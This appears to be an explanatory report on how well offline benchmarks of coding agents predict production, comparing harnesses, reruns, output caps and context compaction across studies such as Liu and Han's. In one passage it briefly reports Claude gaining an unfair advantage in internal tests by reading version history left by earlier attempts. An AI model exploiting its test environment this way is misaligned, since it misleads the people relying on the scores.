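# How well offline evaluations of coding agents match production, and how harness and tool differences distort them

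## What exactly is tested when a coding agent is evaluated?

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that gives it instructions, tools and a machine to work on. The model outputs a request such as "run the tests", the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model produces a closing message. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the Cursor code editor all work this way. Older coding models completed the line a programmer was typing or answered questions in a chat window, so a test could compare one piece of text with another. An agent may open files, run commands and edit code over dozens of steps, and leaves behind a changed codebase.

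Companies test coding agents before release, mostly on prepared or recorded tasks whose results no real user receives. They hope the results of this *offline evaluation* will hold in production, meaning the product developers use. A score listed beside a model's name measures the model and the software around it together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the failings of coding benchmarks, adds the context and the environment to what is tested, because changing the software, context or environment can move a score about as much as a new generation of model does.

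### From the request to the changed file

*How the agent loop works* (Anthropic) traces how Claude Code's agent loop handles a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the corresponding loop in Codex.

The developer types the sentence into the *client*, an editor or command-line program on their own computer. The client adds a good deal of other text. Before the developer's sentence, Codex puts a description of the sandbox (which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network), rules about when to ask permission, any standing instructions from the developer or the project, and the current folder and shell. Cursor's agent also starts with the operating system, the state of version control and the files the developer has recently viewed, according to *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz).

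The next component is the *backend*, the company's servers, whose role differs between products. The Codex client supplies the instructions and tool definitions, and OpenAI's server adds a system message and sets the order of the parts. Cursor's *Privacy FAQs* state that every request goes through Cursor's backend, even when developers use their own key for the model, because the backend does the final assembly of the prompt. Search also depends on servers. Cursor stores its codebase search index in an outside company's database, and for a web search, a separate language model reads the conversation and the current file to write the query. An agent rebuilt from the client's code alone would lack all of this.

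The finished prompt goes to the *serving stack*, the hardware and software that run the model's weights and produce its tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request to run the project's tests. The client runs them, gets three failures, and adds that output to the prompt for the next model call. The model then calls tools to read auth.ts and its test file. Next it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, and the three failing tests now pass. Its fourth output is a message reporting the fix, and the loop ends because that output contains no tool call. The client may ask the developer's permission before an edit or a command. If the developer refuses, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and usually tries another approach.

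The *harness* is the software around the model: the system prompt, the tools, the loop that runs them and the handling of conversation history. Many papers call it a "scaffold". In production, it can run partly in the client and partly in the backend. The harness sends the system prompt and tool definitions, together called the *preamble*, with every model call. If the developer replies, it sends the earlier messages and tool results along with the new message, so the prompt keeps growing. The model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. Before the conversation reaches that limit, the harness performs *compaction*, replacing the old history with something shorter.

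Definitions of a "turn" also differ. Anthropic counts each round of tool calls as a turn, while Bolin counts everything from the developer's message to the agent's closing reply as one. A limit of two turns by Anthropic's count would stop the run above before the edit.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that Cursor trained for its own agent, gives the process in notation. Starting from a prompt $x$, the agent takes actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$, each with one or more tool calls, and the tools return responses $y_1, \ldots, y_T$. With $h_i$ for the history that the model has in front of it at step $i$, the rule is

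$$a_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i), \qquad h_1 = x, \qquad h_{i+1} = (h_i, a_i, y_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. In words: the model samples its next action given the whole history so far, which begins as the prompt and grows by one action and its responses at every step. The result is the final state of the environment: the files, and whatever else the commands changed. What the harness adds at the start sits in $x$, and what the machine returns sits in the $y$ terms. So a test can use identical weights and still diverge from production at the first step, because the system prompt differs by a paragraph, or at the fifth, because a command timed out. Every later action then depends on the difference.

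### What an offline test puts in each place

A test can keep any of these layers or replace it with something simpler. The most complete tests run their tasks in a *replica*, a separate copy of the production client and backend. Cursor starts one for each evaluation job. Most public tests keep far less of the production system.

| Layer | In production | In a typical offline test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes a short request, approves or refuses actions, replies | A written task, sent once, with nobody to reply |
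| Client | Editor or command-line program with the developer's settings and open files | A script that starts the agent, or a benchmark's own simple harness |
| Backend | Final prompt, search, routing, current settings | Nothing, or a replica |
| Serving stack | The company's live servers | A public programming interface (API), sometimes another company's servers |
| Machine | The developer's computer or a cloud machine, with real services behind it | A fresh container (an isolated software environment) with set limits |
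| Judgement | The developer keeps, changes or discards the code | Hidden tests, sometimes a second language model |

A change of serving stack is easy to overlook because the model's name stays the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, sent the same questions to open models through different hosting companies, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short. One never received the correct reasoning-effort setting, so all three effort levels performed alike. The test was mostly multiple-choice science questions. An agent makes many model calls per task, so such faults presumably have more chances to hurt its performance.

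Starting each attempt from a clean environment makes a test more repeatable but a little less like production, because a developer's own machine is full of leftovers such as half-finished edits and old branches. Anthropic still advises a clean start. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

### Terms for a test and its result

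A *configuration* is one exact combination of model, harness version, settings, tools, machine and serving stack. Each attempt at a task produces a *trajectory*, the full record of model messages, tool calls, tool results and final state. A grader, usually a program, determines whether the attempt passed. The agent's closing message is poor evidence of success. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent reports a successful booking, but the attempt passes only if the reservation exists in the database.

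The *pass rate* is the share of tasks whose final result passes the grader. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports a baseline agent that solved 21 of 36 tasks, a pass rate of 58.33%. Solving one more task would have raised the rate by 2.8 percentage points.

Scores also vary without any change to the agent, because the model samples its output. A *rerun* is the same configuration run again on the same tasks, and a *flip* is a task that passes in one run and fails in another. Flips can cancel out. If three tasks go from pass to fail and three others go from fail to pass, the pass rate stays the same. Consistency may matter more to a developer than the average does. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt. In three attempts, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of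 succeeding at least once.

Graders make mistakes as well. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher found unclear tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. With those problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

Two public benchmarks supply much of the evidence on coding agents. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 issues (bug reports and change requests) from 12 open-source Python projects that professional developers had screened for clear wording and fair tests. The agent receives an issue and the codebase, and it succeeds if, after its edit, hidden tests that had failed now pass and others that had passed still do.

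Terminal-Bench gives an agent a written instruction and a container with a command line. The agent has to complete a whole task, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system, and tests then check the result. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Every frontier model it tested could also reproduce some fixes or task details from memory. Terminal-Bench has reached version 4.0. Its maintainers changed the time and memory limits and removed eight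 tasks. They consider such changes a reason to rerun every agent, so a Terminal-Bench score means little without its version number.

### Fidelity and predictive validity

An evaluation's *fidelity* is how closely its configuration and conditions match those in production. Its *predictive validity* is whether its scores predict what developers experience. An evaluation can have high fidelity and still predict developers' experience poorly.

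An evaluation can reproduce production exactly and still miss a problem that developers will complain about. Cursor trained Composer 2 in environments that closely imitated real sessions, with tools representative of the product and a copy of its backend, and noticed the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. If such an evaluation graded this model with unit tests, working code would pass despite the comments, and a developer would have to delete them. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* reports this type of failure from the live product, where output can look correct to a grader and still feel worse to a developer, but it doesn't say how often this happens.

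The reverse is possible too. If one model is far better than another, a bare harness will probably rank them correctly.

Companies use *online evaluation* to find out what developers experience. They measure how an agent performs with live users, usually in a randomised comparison of two versions. Heule and Katz describe two of Cursor's measures. One is the share of the agent's code that remains in the codebase after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model checks the user's replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report. These measures are also proxies; for example, a developer in a hurry may keep mediocre code.

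The distinction helps interpret Cursor's complaint that public benchmark scores track real usefulness only loosely. Cursor blames unrepresentative tasks, over-detailed instructions, solutions that leak into training data, and grading that mostly considers correctness. The median task description in its internal benchmark, CursorBench, is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it examined. Cursor has an interest in preferring its own benchmark, and outsiders cannot inspect the tasks. Still, if the diagnosis is even roughly right, copying the production setup exactly would fix none of the four problems, because fixing them requires different tasks and graders.

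### Two meanings of "shadow deployment"

Engineers use the phrase "shadow deployment" for two different arrangements. Cursor uses it for a private replica of its backend, which supports the agent's tools during training runs and the preparation of training data. The replica runs production software, but the agent works on prepared tasks. Elsewhere the phrase usually means *traffic mirroring*, in which a company sends a copy of live requests to a candidate agent and nothing the agent does reaches the users who made them.

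Mirroring suits systems that give single answers, such as a translation service, where staff can compare how the current and new versions translate the same sentence. With a coding agent, the comparison can become invalid after the first step, because tool calls change the environment. If the new version worked on the developer's own files, two agents would be editing the same code and interfering with each other's test runs. The new version therefore needs its own copy of the machine, including uncommitted edits and running programs. Cursor's internal platform can copy a whole cloud machine, including its memory, in the middle of a task, which makes the copying manageable when the agent runs on the company's machines.

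Outside services are harder to handle because a command that migrates a shared database or charges an account would take effect twice, once for the live agent and once for the candidate. The company can block the second command, but the candidate then receives an error where the live agent received a success, and bases every later action on a different response ($y$ in Cursor's notation).

A company could instead mirror each model call separately, giving the candidate the live agent's history up to that point and never running the tool calls it produces. This removes the side effects, but the candidate is always continuing another agent's work, and it produces only proposed next actions, with no finished change to grade.

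The developer approves or refuses only the live agent's commands, and their next message responds to what that agent did. *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* (tianpan.co) makes this point about conversational systems generally. If a candidate's first answer is slightly vaguer, the user might ask a follow-up question or give up, but the mirrored logs would show neither. The post is a personal blog entry that relies on a scenario rather than data, though its reasoning seems sound. It concludes that mirroring amounts to a more expensive offline evaluation. For coding agents, mirroring may be even less useful than that, since an offline task at least lets the agent finish and has a grader. Mirroring can still expose crashes, malformed output and rate limits on real requests.

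A simulated user could supply the missing replies. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), an account of training Cursor's model on live use, describes the user as much harder to simulate than the computer and warns that a model of the user introduces its own errors. To learn how developers respond to a candidate, a company eventually has to let some of them use it.

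## How much does changing the harness change the pass rate?

An offline test often runs the model in a different harness from the one developers use. Estimates of how much changing the harness alone, with the same model weights, changes the pass rate range from no detectable effect to nearly 48 percentage points. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers made the comparisons, but some of the large effects are real.

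### Evidence for large effects

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. Its main example is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified with longer tasks. The model solved 45.9% of the tasks in SEAL, a standardised harness for comparing models, and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models, all running in SEAL. Both figures come from a leaderboard published by the vendor Morph, and Zhang and colleagues did not run the comparison themselves.

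They also cite results on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness built for this kind of bug-fixing, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap between the same two harnesses was nearly 48 points.

The gap for Opus 4.5 is smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) quotes 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The lower figure matches the score Cursor lists for the model in Claude Code, so Claude Code was apparently the worse of the two harnesses, although it scored 9.5 points higher than SEAL on SWE-bench Pro. A harness that does better on one benchmark may therefore not do better on another, even with the same model.

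Pass rates vary much more on the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6, ranging from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. The margins of error are under 3 points, so chance cannot explain a gap of almost 22 points.

For its report on Composer 2, Cursor ran other companies' models in its own harness and printed the results beside the scores those companies had published. One of the two benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual, contains bug-fixing tasks in several programming languages.

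| Model | Benchmark | Cursor's harness (%) | Developer's own figure (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench | 66.5 | 75.1 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Terminal-Bench | 64.8 | 77.3 | −12.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Terminal-Bench | 60.5 | 62.2 | −1.7 |
| GLM-5 | Terminal-Bench | 59.6 | 56.2 | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | −3.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 75.8 | 77.8 | −2.0 |
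| Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.8 | 76.2 | −2.4 |
| GLM-5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.9 | 73.3 | −6.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | −7.9 |

Cursor's score is lower in eight of the nine pairs. The harness may not be the only reason, because the developers may also have used different prompts, reasoning settings or time limits. Cursor also sells a competing model and had little incentive to raise its rivals' scores. For Anthropic's models on Terminal-Bench, Cursor reported Claude Code's leaderboard scores instead of its own results. These scores are 7 to 8 points below those Anthropic had published for the same models.

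Safety refusals, rather than the harness, explain part of the two largest gaps. OpenAI's safety filters refused five Terminal-Bench tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored the refusals as zero. Cursor doesn't say which version of Terminal-Bench it used, but its Claude Code score for Opus 4.5 matches the one quoted for version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, so each task would be worth 1.1 points. If the models would have solved every refused task, the refusals account for 5.6 points of GPT-5.4's 8.6-point gap and 3.4 points of GPT-5.3 Codex's 12.5-point gap.

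Those are upper limits. It is more reasonable to suppose that each model would have solved the refused tasks about as often as the others:

$$66.5 \times \frac{89}{84} \approx 70.5, \qquad 64.8 \times \frac{89}{86} \approx 67.1$$

On that assumption, the refusals account for 4.0 points of GPT-5.4's gap, or nearly half, and 2.3 points of GPT-5.3 Codex's gap, or less than a fifth. About 10 points of GPT-5.3 Codex's gap remain unexplained.

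### Why single runs mislead

Most published harness comparisons run each combination of model and harness once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much a score varies between runs of the same configuration. The study tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two sampling temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choices are). Each of the twelve configurations ran ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories.

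The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 2.1 points, so two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty. A benchmark with fewer tasks would show more variation.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. The model should then always choose its most probable next token, but small numerical differences in the serving stack can change which token that is. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task were identical for 93 tokens. One run then planned to search for a particular class and looked in a single file, while the other planned to check the source code and searched the whole directory. The first run broke the file by putting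 its new method in the wrong place, and the second solved the task.

In a small experiment of their own, Vats and Golev ran two models once each in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark of the same kind. Differences between harnesses ranged from 0 to 8 points. The largest, between Goose and OpenCode with the model MiniMax M2.5, had a 95% interval from 0 to 18, and the other intervals all included zero. The 8-point figure is itself uncertain, because Vats and Golev's separate count of failures implies a gap of 10 points for the same pair. They also gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, which removes one of the ways harnesses normally differ.

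Some harness effects remain after repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found one of the largest on record, although they were not studying harnesses as such. At the recommended temperature, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, their own minimal harness, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a research harness with more features. Qwen3-32B did better in R2E-Gym, with 23.9% against 16.4%. With ten runs in each harness, chance cannot explain either gap. However, nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls per task, while R2E-Gym allowed 100.

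### Liu and Han's comparison with reruns

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares swapping the harness with rerunning the same harness as a control, using seven models and three production harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long system prompts, file-editing tools and automatic compaction. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and little else. Liu and Han left most settings at their defaults and blocked network access except to the model.

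Liu and Han divided 492 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified into a set of the 45 hardest, which human annotators had expected to take a programmer more than an hour, and a set of the other 447, of which 445 could be scored. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four also attempted the larger one. Liu and Han reran every model in at least one harness, and five of the seven in all three.

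This is how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved. A cell with several numbers gives separate runs of the same configuration.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 10 | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43) and 20 | 17 and 18 | 17 and 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 and 23 | 22 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22 and 19 | 20 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
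| HY4-Preview | 23 and 24 | 26 and 24 | 21 and 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24 and 23 | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37 and 36 | 37 | 38 |

Each of the three harnesses had the highest pass rate with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the other, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses' pass rates were within 1.5 points of each other. Reruns matter because the gap between harnesses can change from one run to the next. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, a lead of 11 points, but all three harnesses solved 24 tasks in the second.

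Liu and Han then counted flips. Suppose that $b$ tasks pass only in the first of two runs, $c$ pass only in the second, and $n$ is the number of tasks. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{difference in pass rate} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

On the hard set, the median flip rate was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a harness swap and 26% for a model swap. On the larger set with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a rerun flipped 6 to 8% of tasks and a harness swap 7 to 8%. The model-swap figure depends on which models are in the study, and these solved from about a quarter to four-fifths of the hard tasks. Swapping two models of similar strength might flip fewer tasks.

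Equal flip rates do not by themselves prove that harnesses perform equally well. If a harness swap flipped 13% of tasks and every flip went the same way, the pass rate would change by 13 points. Liu and Han therefore also looked for a pattern in the flips. With the two Qwen models, they found 12 tasks on which two harnesses disagreed in both the first and the second run. On 5 of them the same harness passed both times, and on the other 7 the harnesses swapped results, which is roughly what chance would produce. A developer who reads through such tasks looking for a harness's strengths may be studying random differences that would not repeat in another run.

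Swapping the harness also changed which source files the agents edited only slightly more than a rerun did. Liu and Han compared the sets of files that two attempts had changed, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The score was 0.80 when the second attempt was a rerun, 0.79 when it used a different harness and 0.74 when it used a different model.

The larger task set allows tighter limits on the pass rate itself. Four models and three pairs of harnesses give twelve differences, and for eight of them the 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, so Liu and Han conclude that swapping them changes the pass rate by less than 2 points on average. They chose the 5-point limit after running the tasks, but it is stricter than the 10-point limit they had planned.

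In the larger set, the gap between harnesses for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed from one run to the next. In the first run, all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A team that had made only the second run could have reported a false or at least exaggerated harness effect, even with 445 tasks and a proper statistical test.

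Liu and Han also tested whether their result held outside bug-fixing, but with only one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and two runs per harness. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code ranked first in the first run and last in the second.

### Does a model do best in its developer's own harness?

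Developers might train a model with their own harness in mind, so a test in another harness could understate the performance users get. Liu and Han found at most a small advantage of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, against 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 tasks from the larger set, Claude Code solved 11 that mini-SWE-agent failed, and mini-SWE-agent solved 3 that Claude Code failed. Claude Code's lead of 2.0 points (90% interval 0.4 to 3.9) was not significant after correction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the hard tasks in DeepSeek's own command-line harness, within the range of its results in the three other harnesses.

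METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a similar result from a different test. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can be, in human working time, for the model to complete it at a given success rate. Opus 4.5 did not have a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's default harnesses, and GPT-5 did not have a longer one in Codex. One of METR's harnesses is a very simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again.

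In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the model DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in R2E-Gym, where it was trained, and 31.4% in nano-agent, which was not part of its training. Its base model, Qwen3-32B, had a larger gap in favor of R2E-Gym even without that training, so the training may not explain any of the 3-point difference.

### Effects that change direction with the model

Liu and Han found two exceptions large enough to matter. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because it does not ask the model to continue when a single response is cut off at the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. Someone who tested only Qwen3.8-27B would have reached the opposite conclusion about OpenCode from someone who tested only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

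Of the two exceptions, the deficit with Qwen3.8-27B is better supported, since it was measured on 445 tasks and has a plausible mechanism. The lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes from 45 tasks, is the largest of 21 differences on that set, and shrank to under 2 points on the larger set. It may be partly luck, or OpenCode may help this model only on difficult tasks.

The effect of a model setting can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han switched off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. The rises are well within the noise, but the fall may not be.

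### Variance shares in SWE-Bench Pro V2

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks and reports results for three open-weight models in three harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, which also adds tools for reading, searching and editing files. Across the harnesses, GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling varied more, scoring 84.1% in Pi, 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode.

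Dan and colleagues then divided the variation in outcomes (solved or failed) among its possible sources. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and the interaction of model and harness for 0.36%. They attribute the remaining 65.0% to variation between runs of the same task.

Single outcomes are very noisy, so the harness's 0.29% share of their variance still corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points in pass rate between harnesses. The average pass rate in the experiment was about 94%, which makes the variance of a single outcome about $0.94 \times 0.06 \approx 0.056$, and the square root of 0.29% of that is about 0.013. The same calculation gives about 3.9 points between models, so on this evidence the harness matters roughly a third as much as the model.

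The figure for run-to-run variation is probably too high. Dan and colleagues counted one attempt per task for each combination of model and harness, so they couldn't distinguish a task that suits one harness better from one that happened to pass once. Liu and Han's reruns are better evidence on that point.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that their thesis would be refuted if an experiment varied both model and harness on long tasks, used models of comparable strength, and found more variance between models than between harnesses. Dan and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, and in it the model accounts for about four times as much variance as the harness and the model-harness interaction combined. A defender of the thesis could reply that most of the variance between models comes from Inkling, which is clearly weaker than the other two. Without Inkling, the remaining models differ by less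 than 1 point on average, and the choice of harness matters at least as much as the choice of model.

That reply is fair, but it makes the thesis much less surprising. If researchers select models with nearly equal scores, almost any harness effect will be larger than the difference between the models. This also applies to the six models that scored within 4.9 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, covered a wider range of models. Its scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness and 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model.

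### Reconciling the large and small estimates

Some of the disagreement comes from relying on single runs. Rerunning the same setup can change the pass rate by a few points, and people who collect examples of harness effects will tend to pick the largest gaps. Together, these could explain a fair part of the 5.7-point gap for Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, but not the 22-point gap between Claude Code and ForgeCode.

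Each harness also needs an adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark, and some comparisons use adapters that aren't equally complete. Liu and Han point to *Claw-SWE-bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), where the pass rates of five harnesses with the same model were 27.4 points apart. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. A gap of that size can reflect the adapter more than the harness a developer would use.

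Tight limits make the harness matter more. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept. Changing how the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. In Liu and Han's experiment, most attempts never reached a limit, but attempts did reach one in the best-documented exception. The 100-call limit may also explain part of Devstral-2's poor result in R2E-Gym, although nobody has rerun the test with equal limits.

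Liu and Han tested general products as shipped, whereas a company that enters a leaderboard can adapt its harness to that benchmark, with prompts and checks that suit its tasks, and can choose a higher reasoning effort. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which automated changes to a harness raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Even if such gains are real on the benchmark, a developer may learn little from them about how the same harness would perform on other work.

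Even in the careful studies, the effect of changing the harness depends on the model. Devstral-2 and Qwen3-32B did better in opposite harnesses over ten runs each. Inkling lost 6 to 8 points in Pi, while GLM-5.3 lost nothing. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) already treats this dependence on the model as an established finding. A company that tests in one harness and ships another will therefore most likely see the pass rate change by a few points or less, but it cannot predict the exceptions, or even their direction, from results with a different model.

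### What Liu and Han cannot exclude

The bound of 2 points applies to an average over four models, so a harness could raise one model's pass rate by 3 points and lower another's by 3 without changing the average. For a single model, one attempt at each of the 445 tasks is not enough to reliably detect gaps smaller than roughly 5 points. Four of the twelve differences on the larger set exceeded 5 points, and all four involved OpenCode and the two Qwen models.

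Companies compete over differences smaller than that. Liu and Han mention that Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code for its own harness. Liu and Han's results neither support nor refute a claim of that size.

The tasks may also hide some differences between harnesses. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some SWE-bench Verified fixes from memory, and cutting off network access doesn't prevent this. A model that remembers a fix will probably succeed in any reasonable harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 to 95% of the larger set, and the models in Dan and colleagues' comparison mostly scored above 95%, so better harnesses had little room to raise the pass rate.

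All three of Liu and Han's harnesses ran in containers that could reach only the model and a package mirror. A product such as Cursor also depends on its own servers for search and for assembling the prompt. Replacing one self-contained harness with another is a smaller change than removing those servers, and none of these studies measured the effect of removing them.

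## Which differences in prompts, tools and context handling change the result?

Comparing whole harnesses can show that the pass rate changes, but not which part of the harness caused the change. To find the cause, researchers change one part and keep the rest fixed. They report effects from zero to more than 50 points.

### Output caps

A harness limits the length of each model response. A model that reasons at length may reach this *output cap* before it calls a tool. When that happens, Claude Code sends a message asking the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. This may explain part of OpenCode's 8- to 9-point deficit with Qwen3.8-27B.

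On the larger task set, Liu and Han found 34 OpenCode attempts with this model that ended at the cap of 32,000 tokens. All but one failed, and in 32 of them the agent had not edited any file. Claude Code's responses reached its cap in 52 attempts on the same tasks, but only one ended there, and 69% of the 52 passed.

Liu and Han then reran OpenCode on 73 tasks where the cap had ended an attempt, twice with the old cap and twice with a cap of 131,000 tokens. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with the larger cap, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Adding Claude Code's continuation message to OpenCode also had no clear effect. On 41 affected tasks, the average pass rate was 63% with the message and 59% without it (p = 0.29).

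Few responses were cut off in the test of the continuation message, because a response that reaches the cap in one run often stays below it in the next. Unmodified OpenCode passed 59% of its new attempts at the 41 tasks, all of which it had failed the first time. The modified version sent the message in only 15% of attempts.

The cap's share of the deficit is therefore uncertain. If the 34 attempts had passed at the 76% rate of OpenCode's uninterrupted attempts, OpenCode would have solved about 25 more tasks, worth 5.6 points. The rerun with the larger cap produced a total of 13 more passes across two runs, which is worth 1.5 points on the full set if the cap makes no difference on the other tasks. Both estimates are smaller than the deficit, so something else probably contributed.

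The rest of the harness also affects whether a model reaches the cap. In mini-SWE-agent, the same model never wrote more than 13,000 tokens in one response.

### Context limits and compaction

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), Fan, Zhang and colleagues ran four open-weight models in a harness they had built with interchangeable parts. One version had no context management, so an attempt ended when the conversation outgrew the context window. Four others removed old tool output, summarised the history, or did both. The table gives the average gain in pass rate from managing the context, in percentage points.

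| Context window (tokens) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Most of the gain from context management comes from preventing overflow. Without it, 78.7% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified overflowed the smallest context window and 8.7% overflowed the largest. The choice among the four methods mattered much less. Two of them let the model retrieve text that the harness had removed, but the models rarely did so, and the option did not improve the pass rate.

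Lewis found the same pattern, with harness changes helping less as the context window grew. The changes added 29 solved tasks with a 20,480-token window, but only 11 with a 43,008-token window (from 76 to 87 of the 169). With 262,144 tokens, the improved harness solved 101 tasks and the control solved 102. The improved harness starts shortening tool results once the prompt fills half the window. It keeps the newest four whole and shortens the others more the older they are. It also warns the model about repeated failures and corrects some commands, so shortening may not explain the whole gain.

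Lewis's control, like Fan and colleagues' simplest version, stopped when the context window was full, so both studies mainly show that ending an attempt early hurts results. At the smallest window, Lewis's improved harness also helped three other models, and Devstral solved 53 tasks instead of 22. One benefit remained at the largest window. On FeatureBench, another coding benchmark, the average share of required tests that the agent fixed rose from 23.9% to 30.7%, although each version fully solved only five tasks.

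Agents can still overflow a context window of ordinary size. In Liu and Han's experiment, mini-SWE-agent, which has no compaction, overflowed a 131,000-token window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks when running Qwen3.8-27B. But the other two harnesses solved only 3 of those 11, so the model would probably have failed most of them anyway.

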